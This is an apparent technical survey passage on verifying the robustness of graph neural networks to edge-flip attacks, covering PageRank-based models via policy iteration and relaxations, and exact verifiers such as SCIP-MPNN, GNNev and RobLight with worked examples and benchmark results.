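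Choosing the fragile edges F more carefully helps only a little. An evaluator can exclude every insertion at a chlorine atom, but whether a carbon atom can take another bond depends on which of its other bonds the attacker has deleted. The specification should therefore also cap the number of bonds at each atom in the final graph. Liu and colleagues' verifier already limits the number of flips at each node with a sum, and a cap on final bonds could take the same form. It would exclude many impossible molecules, but not possible molecules whose correct label differs from the original molecule's.

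### Is a wide set still a safe choice?

Defenders of broad specifications can correctly argue that extra graphs do not weaken a "robust" verdict, because they only make the test harder and the certificate still covers the realistic graphs in the set. But the verdict guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. If the correct label for some of those realistic graphs differs from the prediction, the network is wrong on them.

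The reply fails for a "not robust" verdict, which may depend on a single graph. In the earlier example with five fragile pairs and B = 2, only one of the 16 permitted graphs had a negative margin. If that graph can't occur, or if the new prediction is correct for it, the network has no fault within the budget. When the set of permitted graphs is wide, the share of nodes judged "not robust" is therefore an upper limit on the share that is really vulnerable, and on a benchmark like MUTAG it could be far too high.

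Comparisons between models depend less on whether the measure takes label changes into account. On their artificial graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that the models ranked in the same order either way under strong attacks, but the order could change significantly under weak ones.

An exact verifier can return the graph that changed the prediction, which lets the evaluator check a "not robust" verdict. If the graph represents a molecule, a chemist or a validity checker can determine whether that molecule is possible. If it isn't, the evaluator can exclude the graph and run the verifier again, until the verifier finds a valid graph that changes the prediction or proves that none is left. An expert must still judge the correct label of a valid graph, but for one molecule instead of the whole admissible set.

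## Verifying PageRank-based models: exact with per-node budgets, hard with a global one

Exact verifiers usually must search combinations of edge flips, because the effect of one flip depends on the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann showed that PageRank-based models can be verified exactly without this search if the attacker has only per-node budgets. When there was also a global budget, they could compute only a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

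### PageRank and π-PPNP

PageRank measures the importance of a node by imagining a walker on the graph. At each step, the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability α and otherwise jumps to a random node. A node's PageRank score is the share of time the walker spends there. In personalised PageRank, every jump leads back to the same node t, so nodes that are easy to reach from t get high scores. The scores for all choices of t form the matrix

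$$\Pi = (1-\alpha)\,(I - \alpha D^{-1}A)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix and D⁻¹A, as before, averages over each node's outgoing edges. Row t holds the scores for a walker that restarts at t, and its entries add up to 1.

A model called PPNP uses such scores to make predictions. An ordinary neural network first computes one score per class for each node from that node's features alone. These scores form a matrix H. The model then averages them over the graph, giving more weight to nodes with a higher PageRank score. The original PPNP uses a symmetric variant of Π. Bojchevski and Günnemann use Π itself, which they report predicts about as well, and call their version π-PPNP. Its margin at node t between the predicted class y and a rival class c is

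$$m(t) = \sum_u \Pi_{tu}\,(H_{u,y} - H_{u,c})$$

Each node u adds to the margin the difference between its scores for y and c, weighted in proportion to the time the walker spends at u. Flipping an edge changes Π but not H, so the margin is a linear function of row t of Π. Message-passing networks lack this structure because they apply ReLU after each aggregation, and verifying them is NP-complete.

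The formula also covers two simpler methods, so the same verifier works for them too. In label propagation, H contains the known labels of the training nodes. In feature propagation, H contains the features multiplied by a weight matrix.

### The attack as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes someone who moves between states and chooses an action in each one. The action determines the probabilities of the next state, and each state pays a reward. Here the states are the nodes, and an action at node v is a choice of which fragile pairs starting at v to flip. The reward at node u is

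$$r_u = -(H_{u,y} - H_{u,c})$$

so the attacker lowers the margin by steering the walker towards nodes that vote for c. A policy specifies one action for every node, so each policy corresponds to one altered graph.

The idea comes from work on web search. In *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection*, Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009) asked how high or low a page's PageRank could be when some links were "fragile", either because they might be broken or because a webmaster could switch them on and off. They formulated the problem as a Markov decision process and proved that it can be solved in polynomial time.

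Let x_i be the total reward that a walker starting at node i can expect before its first jump. It satisfies

$$x_i = r_i + \alpha \cdot (\text{average of } x_j \text{ over the nodes } j \text{ that } i \text{ points to})$$

and the margin at t is −(1−α)x_t. The attacker therefore wants to make x_t as large as possible.

### Policy iteration, line by line

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. The algorithm of Bojchevski and Günnemann works as follows:

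1. Start with any set W of flips from F.
2. Apply W to the clean graph and solve the linear system (I − αD⁻¹A)x = r, which gives x_i for every node.
3. Compute an improvement score for every fragile pair (i, j), using the clean adjacency matrix A^G for the sign:

$$l_{ij} = (1 - 2A^G_{ij})\left(x_j - \frac{x_i - r_i}{\alpha}\right)$$

4. At each node v, keep only the pairs with positive scores. If there are more than b_v of them, keep the b_v with the highest scores.
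5. Combine the pairs from all nodes into the new W. If W has not changed, stop and return it. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

In the score, the fraction (x_i − r_i)/α is the current average of x over the nodes that i points to. Inserting an edge from i to j raises this average if x_j is above it, and deleting an edge to j raises the average if x_j is below it. The factor 1 − 2A^G is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so the score is positive if the flip helps the attacker.

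In early rounds, the flip with the highest score is not always the best one. Suppose a node has edges to two nodes with x-values of 1 and −1, so the average is 0, and the attacker has one flip. Inserting an edge to a node with value 1.5 scores 1.5, and deleting the edge to the node with value −1 scores 1. The algorithm chooses the insertion, which raises the average to 0.5, although the deletion would raise it to 1. If the other values stay the same, the deletion scores 1.5 in the next round and the insertion only 1. The algorithm can then switch to the deletion because it chooses flips afresh from the clean graph in each round. If a round leaves W unchanged, no permitted choice at any node would give a higher average, so the policy is optimal.

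The algorithm must stop eventually because there are finitely many policies and each round strictly improves on the last, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains for policy iteration in general.

### An example with three nodes

An example graph has the edges 1→2, 2→1 and 3→1, with α = 0.5. The only fragile pair is (1, 3), which is not yet an edge, and node 1 has a budget of b_1 = 1. Node 1 is neutral between the classes, node 2 favours y by 1, and node 3 favours c by 2, so the rewards are r = (0, −1, 2).

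With no flips, the linear system is

$$x_1 = 0.5\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = -1 + 0.5\,x_1, \qquad x_3 = 2 + 0.5\,x_1$$

Its solution is x = (−2/3, −4/3, 5/3). The margin at node 1 is −0.5 × (−2/3) = 1/3, so the model predicts y. The score of the fragile pair is

$$l_{13} = \frac{5}{3} - \frac{-2/3 - 0}{0.5} = 3$$

This is positive and the budget allows one flip, so the algorithm inserts the edge. Node 1 now points to two nodes, and the first equation becomes x_1 = 0.25(x_2 + x_3). The new solution is x = (1/3, −5/6, 13/6), and the margin at node 1 falls to −1/6. In the next round, the pair's score is 13/6 − 2/3 = 3/2. It is still positive, so W stays the same and the algorithm stops. The prediction at node 1 is not robust, and the graph with the added edge is a working attack.

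The same run also certifies node 2, whose margin falls from 2/3 to 5/12 but stays positive. Node 3 needs a second run because its predicted class is c. With the rewards reversed to (0, 1, −2), the fragile pair scores −3, so the attacker does not change it. The worst-case margin at node 3 is 5/6, so the prediction is robust.

### Why per-node budgets keep the method exact

An action at node v only affects where the walker goes next from v. With per-node budgets alone, flips at one node don't change the options at other nodes, so the algorithm can improve each node separately. A node with 20 fragile pairs has up to about a million possible actions, but the algorithm only has to sort 20 scores. Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010) had already proved in *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization* that this kind of problem can be solved in polynomial time if no constraint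 links the choices at different pages.

The same set of flips maximises x at every node, and it depends on the two classes being compared but not on the target. With K classes, K × K runs therefore certify every node in the graph. Cora-ML has seven classes, so 49 runs cover all 2,810 nodes, and the seven that compare a class with itself can be skipped. For a given pair of classes, the attacker gains nothing from a new budget for each target, because one altered graph is the worst for all of them. Different pairs can have different worst graphs.

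It is less clear how many rounds the algorithm needs. Bojchevski and Günnemann state that the number does not depend on the size of the graph, but their proof supports only a weaker claim. It relies on Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers (2011), in *Policy Iteration is well suited to optimize PageRank*, whose bound for a fixed α is

$$O\!\left(\frac{n^2 \log(n\delta)}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

where n is the number of nodes and δ is the number of bits needed to write down the problem. This is polynomial but grows with the graph. A size-independent result does hold for a related method, value iteration, which updates x repeatedly instead of solving the linear system. Fercoq and colleagues show that its error shrinks by at least a factor of α in every step. At α = 0.85, around 85 steps reduce the error to a millionth of its initial size, whatever the size of the graph. But an accurate x is not quite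 the same as the exact best set of flips.

In practice, policy iteration takes far fewer rounds than the bound allows. Hollanders and colleagues generated more than 200 million small random graphs without restarts and never found one that needed more rounds than it had fragile edges. On the larger graphs they tried, policy iteration always took fewer than eight rounds.

### Restrictions that per-node budgets cannot express

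The score for inserting a missing edge (i, j) is x_j minus a number that depends only on i, so possible destinations rank in the same order at every node. If every pair is fragile, the best insertions at all nodes therefore lead to the same few destinations. Fercoq and colleagues call the best destination a "master page". In the worst-case graph, thousands of nodes might link to a single destination, which a platform would probably notice. The budget b_v does not prevent this because it counts only the edges that leave v. A limit on incoming edges would prevent it, but the attacker's choices at different nodes would then depend on each other.

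Undirected graphs cause a similar problem because the algorithm treats the two directions of an edge as separate flips. Bojchevski and Günnemann's preprocessing exactly doubles Pubmed's edge count to 88,648, so the attacker could apparently remove one direction of a link and keep the other. With per-node budgets, a "robust" verdict still covers all undirected flips, but a "not robust" verdict may depend on a one-way link that cannot exist in an undirected graph.

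The problem can become much harder when the choice of one edge restricts the choice of others. Csáji and colleagues proved that maximising PageRank is NP-hard if certain pairs of edges cannot both be present. They conjectured that limiting the total number of active fragile edges would also make it NP-hard.

### Why a global budget makes the problem hard

With a global budget, each flip at one node leaves one fewer for the others. The attacker has to decide which nodes get the flips, and the value of a flip at one node depends on the flips made elsewhere.

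Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that verification with a global budget is hard using the link-building problem, which is to choose the k pages whose new links to page v would raise its PageRank the most. It corresponds to a reward of 1 at v and 0 elsewhere, with F containing the possible links to v, per-node budgets of 1 and B = k. Without the global budget, the problem would be trivial, because a new link to v never lowers its PageRank and the attacker would add them all. With it, the attacker must choose among the links, and the value of each depends on which others are chosen. For example, if page a links only to page b, a new link from b to v already brings some of a's visitors to v, so a link from a to v adds less than it otherwise would.

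Trying every set of k pages takes time that grows roughly like N^k. Link building is W[1]-hard in k, so under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can keep the exponent of N fixed as k grows. Unless P = NP, there is no fast scheme for getting as close to the optimum as we like. These results carry over to the attacker's problem. They also apply to a limit on incoming edges, because the global budget in link building is itself a limit on the new edges into v.

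In link building, the walker restarts at a random node, whereas in a certificate for t it restarts at t. The hardness result still applies, because if t has fixed edges to all other nodes and no incoming edges, a walker that restarts at t and follows an edge arrives at a random node.

*An approximation algorithm for the link building problem* (2012) gives a polynomial-time method whose result is always within a constant factor of the best. This doesn't help much with certificates, because a margin combines positive and negative rewards, and the verifier has to determine whether its minimum is above or below zero.

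### A lower bound in three steps

Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore replace the exact problem with an easier one. They first give every fragile pair (i, j) its own auxiliary node. When the walker leaves i, it chooses at random among i's fixed edges and all its fragile pairs, whether or not these are currently edges. If it chooses a fragile pair, it reaches the auxiliary node, which has two settings. "On" sends the walker to j with probability α, as an ordinary edge would. "Off" sends it straight back to i and subtracts the reward r_i, so that the second visit doesn't pay twice. (The caption of the figure that shows this construction swaps the two settings. The main text is correct and agrees with Csáji and colleagues, who used auxiliary nodes in the same way.)

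The detour doesn't change where the walker ends up. Suppose i has one fixed edge and three fragile pairs, one of which is on. At each attempt, the walker takes the fixed edge with probability 1/4, takes the "on" pair with probability 1/4 and returns to i with probability 1/2. It eventually leaves by each of the two edges with probability 1/2, as it would if i had only those two edges.

This replaces the eight possible actions at i with three separate on-off choices. Without budgets, the attacker's problem is then a linear program, meaning a linear expression optimised under linear constraints, which solvers can handle quickly. It has 2|V| + 3|F| constraints and variables. On the preprocessed Cora-ML graph, that is about 36,000 if every edge is fragile and 23.7 million if every pair of nodes is.

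The second step adds the budgets. Let q_v be the rate at which the walker visits v in the auxiliary graph, and let d_v be the number of fixed edges and fragile pairs that start at v. Each fragile pair at v receives the same flow of visits, q_v/d_v. Dividing the total flow through the flipped pairs by q_v/d_v therefore gives the number of flips at v, so the local budget is a linear constraint:

$$\text{flow through flipped pairs at } v \;\le\; b_v \,\frac{q_v}{d_v}$$

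The same trick doesn't work for the global budget because flows differ between nodes. One flip at a high-flow node may carry as much flow as a hundred flips at low-flow nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann add a counter between 0 and 1 for each fragile pair. The flow through the flipped setting times (1 − counter) must be zero, so the counter must be 1 whenever the attacker flips the pair. The counters must add up to at most B. This program is still exact, but multiplying variables in the constraints makes it quadratic and non-convex, and no fast general method is known for such problems.

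The third step relaxes these constraints. Let q̄_i be an upper bound on q_i, and let f_ij be the flow through the flipped setting of (i, j). All the product constraints and the global budget reduce to one linear constraint:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in F} f_{ij}\,\frac{d_i}{\bar q_i} \;\le\; B$$

A full flip at i has a flow of q_i/d_i, so it uses q_i/q̄_i of one unit of the budget, which is at most 1. If the walker visits i only a quarter as often as the bound allows, four flips there use one unit. Every graph within the real budget satisfies the constraint, but some graphs that exceed the budget also satisfy it. The resulting minimum is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

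The bound is useful only if each q̄_i is fairly tight. To find q̄_v, Bojchevski and Günnemann run policy iteration with a reward of 1 at v and 0 elsewhere, under the same local budgets. However, this run maximises the PageRank score of v, which leaves out the repeated visits caused by "off" settings. By their conversion formula, q_v is the PageRank score multiplied by d_v/(d_v − k_v), where k_v is the number of "off" pairs at v. A safe q̄_v therefore needs an extra factor of d_v divided by the number of fixed edges at v.

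Without this factor, a certificate could be wrong. Suppose a node has one fixed edge and one fragile edge, and deleting the fragile edge leaves the node's PageRank score at its maximum. The deletion doubles q_v and would count as two units of budget, so the relaxed program would rule it out at B = 1 even though the attacker is allowed to make it. The paper's faster but looser alternative includes the factor, and any reimplementation should add it to the main version too. If the experiments left it out, some nodes reported as certified under a global budget may not be robust.

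### What a negative bound leaves undecided

As with any incomplete verifier, a negative bound does not prove that an attack exists. The relaxed solution behind it may use more than B flips or set a pair partly on and partly off. We can take the flips this solution suggests and, if they fit the budgets, run the model on the altered graph. If the prediction changes, we have found an attack. Otherwise, the node remains undecided.

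The relaxed method also needs more computation per node because it solves a separate program for each pair of target node and rival class. On Cora-ML, the 150 sampled test nodes require 900 programs, whereas 42 runs of policy iteration cover the entire graph under per-node budgets.

### Speed and experimental results

Bojchevski and Günnemann averaged running times over five runs on a 20-core machine. For fragile sets of up to 10,000 pairs, policy iteration found the exact optimum in a few rounds, which took a few seconds. Random graphs with more than 10,000 nodes also took only seconds, even when every edge was fragile. The relaxed program's running time grew linearly with the number of edges.

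For the robustness experiments, they used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and α = 0.85, and averaged the results over five random data splits. With per-node budgets, π-PPNP was considerably more robust than label propagation, which they attribute to its use of node features as well as edges. Feature propagation was about as accurate as π-PPNP but less robust.

Lowering α made π-PPNP much more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%, so they recommend the lowest value that keeps accuracy acceptable. But at α = 0 the walker never leaves t and the model ignores the edges, so part of the gain may be over-robustness.

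### Training with the worst-case margin

The linear margin also makes it easier to train a more robust model. Training needs the gradient of the worst-case margin, which shows how the margin responds to small changes in the model's weights. Although the worst graph can change with the weights, Danskin's theorem lets the training program find that graph, hold it fixed and compute the gradient there. Raising H_{i,y} slightly then raises the worst-case margin at v in proportion to v's PageRank score for node i on that graph.

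Bojchevski and Günnemann tried two training losses. Robust cross-entropy applies the usual classification loss to the worst-case margins instead of the ordinary scores. Earlier work had warned that this can push a model to be too certain even on the worst graph. The second loss therefore keeps the ordinary classification loss and adds a penalty for each labelled node v:

$$\sum_{c \ne y} \max\left(0,\; M - m^*_{y,c}(v)\right)$$

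Here m* is the worst-case margin against class c, and M is a target value. The penalty is zero once the node's worst-case margin against every other class is at least M, so training doesn't keep making the model more certain.

In the Citeseer experiment with s = 10, both losses raised the share of certified nodes, and robust cross-entropy raised it more than the added penalty did. Both also slightly improved predictions on the clean graph. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 with ordinary training, 0.72 with robust cross-entropy and 0.73 with the penalty. These differences are small, and the paper gives no error ranges for them. Both losses used worst-case margins only at labelled nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann suggest including unlabelled nodes, as Zügner and Günnemann did for feature changes.

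## Exact verification of message-passing networks under edge budgets

Message-passing networks lack the linear structure that makes π-PPNP easy to verify. Two edge flips that don't change the prediction separately can change it together, because a ReLU may block the effect of either one alone but not of both. SCIP-MPNN (Hojny et al.), GNNev (Liu et al.) and RobLight (Lu et al.) can still exactly verify networks with up to four layers.

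### Why finding an attack is NP-complete

Lu and colleagues prove that the problem is hard by reducing subset-sum to it. Subset-sum is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the positive integers in a given list add up to exactly q.

They turn a list of n integers into a graph with one node per integer. The node's only feature is the integer itself. Another node has the feature −q, and all n + 1 nodes have an edge into the target t. Every edge is fragile and B = n. The first layer of the network adds up the features that arrive at t, giving a total s, and outputs ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). The second layer gives one class a score of 1/2 and the other a score of

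$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) = |s|$$

Since s is a whole number, the second class wins unless s is zero. Suppose the integers are 3, 5 and 8, and q = 11. On the clean graph, s = 16 − 11 = 5. Deleting the edge from 5 leaves s = 3 + 8 − 11 = 0, which changes the prediction. If q is 12 instead, no subset of the integers adds up to q, so the prediction is robust. The budget is n, not n + 1, because deleting all n + 1 edges would always make s zero.

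The weights are the same for every list of integers, so the problem is hard even for one fixed network. For mean aggregation, the proof multiplies the features by n + 1 so that a non-zero total is still at least 1 after averaging. For max aggregation, the network in the proof grows with the list, so the result for a fixed network covers only sum and mean.

Finding an attack is NP-complete, and proving robustness is coNP-complete. Anyone can check an attack by running the network on the altered graph, but no comparably short proof of robustness is known in general.

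The proof also needs a budget that grows with the graph. For any fixed B, a verifier could try every combination of up to B edge changes in polynomial time, but this soon becomes impractical. With 100 fragile edges and B = 5, it would have to check about 79 million graphs for each target.

### Writing the attack as constraints

GNNev and SCIP-MPNN describe the attacker and the network as a set of constraints, which they pass to a general-purpose solver. In the version of Liu and colleagues, each pair (u, v) in F has a yes-or-no variable p_uv, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair. The budgets are then simple sums:

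$$\sum_{(u,v) \in F} p_{uv} \le B, \qquad \sum_{u : (u,v) \in F} p_{uv} \le b_v \quad \text{for every } v$$

Each pair also has a message variable for every entry of the vector that u might send to v. If h_u is the value of that entry at u, the message depends on the flip as follows:

| Pair (u, v) | Message if not flipped | Message if flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edge | h_u | Not possible |
| Fragile existing edge | h_u | 0 |
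| Fragile missing edge | 0 | h_u |

The solver adds up the messages for sum aggregation and takes the largest for max aggregation. A switched-off message counts as 0, which is harmless for the maximum when all values are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. But if a node's only neighbour has an input feature of −2, a switched-off message would wrongly raise the maximum to 0, so the formula needs a correction when features can be negative.

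With mean aggregation, the number of neighbours also depends on the flips. The constraint therefore requires the number of neighbours times the mean to equal the sum of the messages. This product of two variables makes the problem harder for the solver. Another constraint sets the mean to zero if no neighbours are left.

The remaining constraints describe the weights, the ReLUs and the attacker's aim of making some rival class score at least as high as the predicted class. If no assignment satisfies all the constraints, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, the values of p_uv in a satisfying assignment give an attack. A tie counts as a successful attack here, whereas Lu and colleagues require the rival to score strictly higher.

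The encoding uses up to 5N²D numerical variables for N nodes, where D is the total number of vector entries per node across the input and all layers. In GNNev's three-layer Cora network, D is 1,504, so a receptive field of only 20 nodes can require up to about three million variables.

### Why the solver needs tight bounds

Solvers work best with linear inequalities, so the rules that switch messages on and off have to take that form. Let A be 1 if the edge is present in the altered graph and 0 if it is absent. If the value x at the neighbour must lie between L and U, the formulation that Hojny and colleagues use sets the message m to A·x with four inequalities:

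$$L A \le m \le U A$$

$$x - U(1-A) \le m \le x - L(1-A)$$

If A = 0, the first line forces m to be 0. If A = 1, the second line forces m to equal x.

While searching, the solver temporarily lets A be a fraction, so the bounds matter a lot. Suppose x is 2 and A is 1/2. If the bounds on x are −10 and 10, the inequalities allow any message from −3 to 5, and the solver may have to consider attacks in which a neighbour with the value 2 sends −3. If the bounds show that x is exactly 2, the only possible message is 1. Tighter bounds therefore let the solver rule out more cases without splitting them. They can also show that the input to a ReLU is always positive or always negative, so the solver doesn't have to consider both possibilities.

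### The budget-aware bound for sums

Hojny and colleagues use the budgets to tighten these bounds. For one entry of node v's new vector, let c_u be the smallest contribution that node u could make as a neighbour. To get c_u, they multiply each positive weight by the lower bound of u's corresponding value and each negative weight by the upper bound, then add the products. A plain lower bound is the sum of all the negative c_u, because it allows the attacker to choose any set of neighbours for v, regardless of the clean graph.

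The budget-aware bound starts from the clean neighbours instead. Deleting the edge from u changes the total by −c_u, and inserting a missing edge changes it by c_u. These changes don't depend on one another, so an attacker with k flips at v should choose the k changes that lower the total most. With Δ_u for the change and β for the constant term, the lower bound is

$$\beta + \sum_{u \in N(v)} c_u + \min_{S \subseteq F_v,\ |S| \le k} \; \sum_{u \in S} \Delta_u$$

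where k is the smaller of b_v and B. A verifier can compute the last term by sorting the changes. The upper bound works the same way.

In the earlier example with five fragile pairs, the clean margin is 3.5. Deleting the edges from a, b and c changes it by −2, −1 and +1, and inserting the edges from d and e changes it by −2 and −1. An attacker allowed two flips lowers the margin most by deleting the edge from a and inserting the edge from d, so the bound is 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5. This is the true worst-case margin, because the network has only one layer and the contributions are known exactly. The plain bound is −2.5 for every budget.

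### Max and mean aggregation

Liu and colleagues derive the corresponding bounds for max and mean. Their example has one flip and five possible neighbours, whose values lie in these ranges:

| Neighbour | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edge | 0 | 1 |
| Fragile edge 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fragile edge 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Missing edge 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Missing edge 2 | −2 | 2 |

For max aggregation, the plain lower bound is the lowest value in the table, −3. But an attacker can lower a maximum only by removing the largest values, and one flip can remove only one of them. Deleting fragile edge 2 still leaves fragile edge 1, whose value is at least 2, so the lower bound rises from −3 to 2. In general, with k flips and more than k fragile edges, the bound is the larger of the highest lower bound among the fixed edges and the (k+1)-th highest lower bound among the fragile ones. The upper bound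 in the example stays at 5 because the attacker can leave fragile edge 2 in place.

For a mean, a flip also changes the number of values in the average. The method tries each way of dividing the flips between deletions and insertions. Once the division is fixed, so is the number of neighbours, and the attacker only has to pick the most damaging values. In the example, the lowest mean comes from inserting missing edge 1:

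$$\frac{0 + 2 + 3 - 3}{4} = 0.5$$

The plain method gives −1.67 because it averages the fixed edge with both missing ones, a combination that would take four flips. The upper bound falls only from 3.33 to 3.25.

These bounds are exact for one aggregation but become looser with each layer, because every node's bound assumes that the attacker can use the whole global budget there. If B is 2 and t has three neighbours, the bounds at these four nodes may together assume eight flips. Liu and colleagues measured the average gap between the upper and lower bounds with B = 1 and deletions only. On Cora with sum aggregation, the gap was 0.58 after the first layer, 7.46 after the second and 91.94 after the third, a modest improvement on the plain method's final gap of 104.66. On Yelp, the improvement was much larger, with a final gap of 712 instead of the plain method's 7,880.

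### Tightening during the search: SCIP-MPNN

A solver searches by branching, which means it fixes one yes-or-no variable, solves the resulting smaller problems and discards branches that cannot contain an attack. SCIP-MPNN can compute the bounds once before the search or update them at every branch. Updating helps because, within a branch, some edges are already fixed and part of the budget is already used.

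In an example by Hojny and colleagues, a node in a six-node graph has a budget of three flips. The plain lower bound for its next value is −9, and the budget-aware bound is −4. The solver then removes one edge, keeps another, leaves a missing edge absent and adds a different one. Only the removal and the addition use budget, so one flip is left and the lower bound rises to −1.

The tests covered graph classification with three-layer networks and allowed both edge deletions and insertions. Computing the budget-aware bounds in advance cut the average time on ENZYMES from 606 to 231 seconds with SCIP, an open-source solver. Across both benchmarks, SCIP finished 266 more tasks within the two-hour limit. Updating the bounds during the search made the solver slightly slower on average, at 246 seconds for ENZYMES, but reduced the average time on the 44 robust MUTAG tasks from 336 to 238 seconds.

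Tighter bounds mainly help the solver prove that no attack exists. If there is an attack, the solver only needs to find one, and extra constraints can slow the search. On MUTAG, where most tasks were not robust, the budget-aware bounds increased the average time of Gurobi, a faster commercial solver, from 35 to 60 seconds.

The per-node budgets in these tests were very restrictive. In the results above, a node with the highest degree in its graph had a budget of 2, a node with one edge fewer had a budget of 1, and all others had a budget of 0. Flipping an undirected edge requires budget at both endpoints, so the attacker could change edges only between the best-connected nodes. This probably contributed to the high share of ENZYMES tasks that were robust (60%).

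The solvers also gave contradictory results on some tasks, which Hojny and colleagues excluded from the comparison. Ten global budgets for each of the 188 MUTAG molecules give 1,880 tasks, but the comparison covers only 1,589, leaving out about 15%. A method that is exact in theory can still give a wrong result because solvers round numbers and allow small violations of the constraints.

### One layer at a time: GNNev

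GNNev also calls Gurobi, but it adds the network's layers to the problem one at a time, starting with the last. At first, it lets the inputs to the last layer take any values within their bounds. If no attack exists even then, the node is robust and GNNev stops. Otherwise, it adds the constraints for the layer before and solves again. It returns "not robust" only if an attack is still possible with all the layers included.

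This saves the most work for a robust node in a large graph, because the number of nodes that can affect its prediction grows quickly with each layer. Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with a version that encodes all layers together, using B = 2 and allowing only deletions. On CiteSeer with sum aggregation, GNNev reduced the average time from 13.4 to 10.1 seconds. With mean aggregation, it was faster on 82% of the robust nodes. Graph classification benefits less, since every layer has to include every node.

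### Branching on edges: RobLight

RobLight, by Lu and colleagues, doesn't use a general-purpose solver. They argue that such solvers can't take advantage of a graph network's structure. The program branches only on edges and runs a fast two-part test at each step.

RobLight first evaluates the network with every open pair left as it is in the clean graph. If the prediction has already changed, this graph is an attack. Otherwise, RobLight computes upper and lower bounds on the class scores. If the predicted class's lower bound is at least as high as every rival's upper bound, the branch contains no attack. (The paper prints this comparison in reverse.) If neither check decides the branch, RobLight splits it on an open pair. It first searches the branch where the attacker flips the pair, because this uses up one of the allowed flips and is more likely to change the prediction.

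The five-pair example with B = 2 shows how the search works if RobLight takes the pairs in alphabetical order:

| Step | Decided so far | Flips left | Margin if the rest stays unchanged | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 2 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Unknown |
| 2 | a deleted | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Unknown |
| 3 | a and b deleted | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No attack |
| 4 | a deleted, b kept | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Unknown |
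| 5 | a and c deleted, b kept | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No attack |
| 6 | a deleted, b and c kept | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Unknown |
| 7 | a deleted, b and c kept, d inserted | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Attack |

It finds the attack in seven steps, while there are 16 permitted graphs. If it had chosen d immediately after a, it would have needed only three steps. Because the order affects the number of steps, RobLight first picks pairs close to the target, which affect more of the target's final values.

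A small change to the algorithm gives the robustness radius. After each split, the radius is the smaller of the unflipped branch's radius and one plus the flipped branch's radius. In the example, if the edge from a stays, the attacker needs three other flips, so that branch has a radius of 2. If the edge is gone, one more flip is enough, so that branch has a radius of 0. The overall radius is the smaller of 2 and 0 + 1, which is 1.

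### When a node's local budget runs out

At the start of each step, RobLight checks whether the search has used up any node's local budget. If it has, RobLight can settle that node's remaining open pairs. In an undirected graph, settling a pair also improves the bounds for the node at the other end.

Local budgets can greatly reduce the number of possible attacks. In a MUTAG molecule with 18 atoms, 153 pairs are open. If every local budget is 1, the first flip uses up the budgets of both atoms in the pair, which settles 32 other pairs and leaves 120 open. With B = 5, there are about 41 million ways to choose five flips that don't share an atom, compared with 654 million ways to choose any five.

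### What makes RobLight fast

RobLight stores the values at every node and, after each decision, recomputes only those that the changed edge can affect. For sum and mean aggregation, it also multiplies each neighbour's vector by the weights before aggregating. Suppose a neighbour sends the values 3 and 3, and the next step subtracts the second from the first. The result is 0 with or without the edge. If the program bounds the two sums separately, it may count the neighbour as present for the first value and absent for the second, which gives an upper bound of 3. Multiplying first avoids this impossible combination.

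Lu and colleagues switched these features off in turn, in tests with deletions only and budgets of 10. On Cora with sum aggregation, the average time was 0.002 seconds with all of them and 5.1 seconds with none, counting only tasks that every version solved. The choice of edge was especially important, as the average rose to 0.048 seconds without it. The budget-aware bounds made almost no difference. They need extra sorting at every step and hardly reduced the number of steps, although similar bounds had made SCIP about three times faster.

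### Results for deletions alone

The three tools cover different settings:

| | SCIP-MPNN | GNNev | RobLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search method | SCIP or Gurobi | Gurobi, one layer at a time | Its own branching |
| Aggregation | Sum | Sum, max, mean | Sum, max, mean |
| Rival classes tested | One | One or all | One or all |
| Feature changes | Not in the interface | Yes | No |
| Most layers in its authors' tests | 3 | 3 | 4 |

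Liu and colleagues write that SCIP-MPNN does not implement edge insertions. This seems to be true only for node classification, because Hojny and colleagues ran it with insertions for graph classification, as did Lu and colleagues.

Lu and colleagues compared all three tools on four-layer sum networks, with every existing edge fragile and a time limit of 300 seconds per node. The local budgets equalled the global one, so they had no effect. The tools solved the following numbers of Cora's 2,708 nodes, testing one rival class:

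| Global budget | RobLight | SCIP-MPNN | GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,708 | 2,699 | 2,228 |
| 2 | 2,708 | 2,560 | 1,946 |
| 5 | 2,708 | 1,937 | 1,656 |
| 10 | 2,688 | 1,716 | 1,679 |

Across the four budgets, RobLight averaged 0.36 seconds per solved task, GNNev 27 seconds and SCIP-MPNN 54 seconds. When RobLight and GNNev had to check every rival class, RobLight solved 10,826 of the 10,832 tasks and GNNev solved 8,122. RobLight was slowest with max aggregation, where it can't multiply by the weights first, but it solved 10,813 tasks.

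GNNev had done better in Liu and colleagues' own tests on three-layer networks. It solved every Cora node at all five budgets they tried, and at B = 1 it took an average of 5 seconds, compared with 14 for SCIP-MPNN. The extra layer probably explains much of the difference, since it enlarges the receptive field and the gaps between the bounds. Liu and colleagues also ran SCIP-MPNN with Gurobi, while Lu and colleagues used SCIP because, according to them, the Gurobi version can report that no attack exists when one does.

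At B = 1, the results of SCIP-MPNN and RobLight also conflict on at least 27 Cora nodes. SCIP-MPNN classed 2,541 nodes as robust, but RobLight solved all 2,708 and found only 2,514 robust. Numerical tolerances are one possible cause. Running the network on the attacks that RobLight found should easily settle the disagreement.

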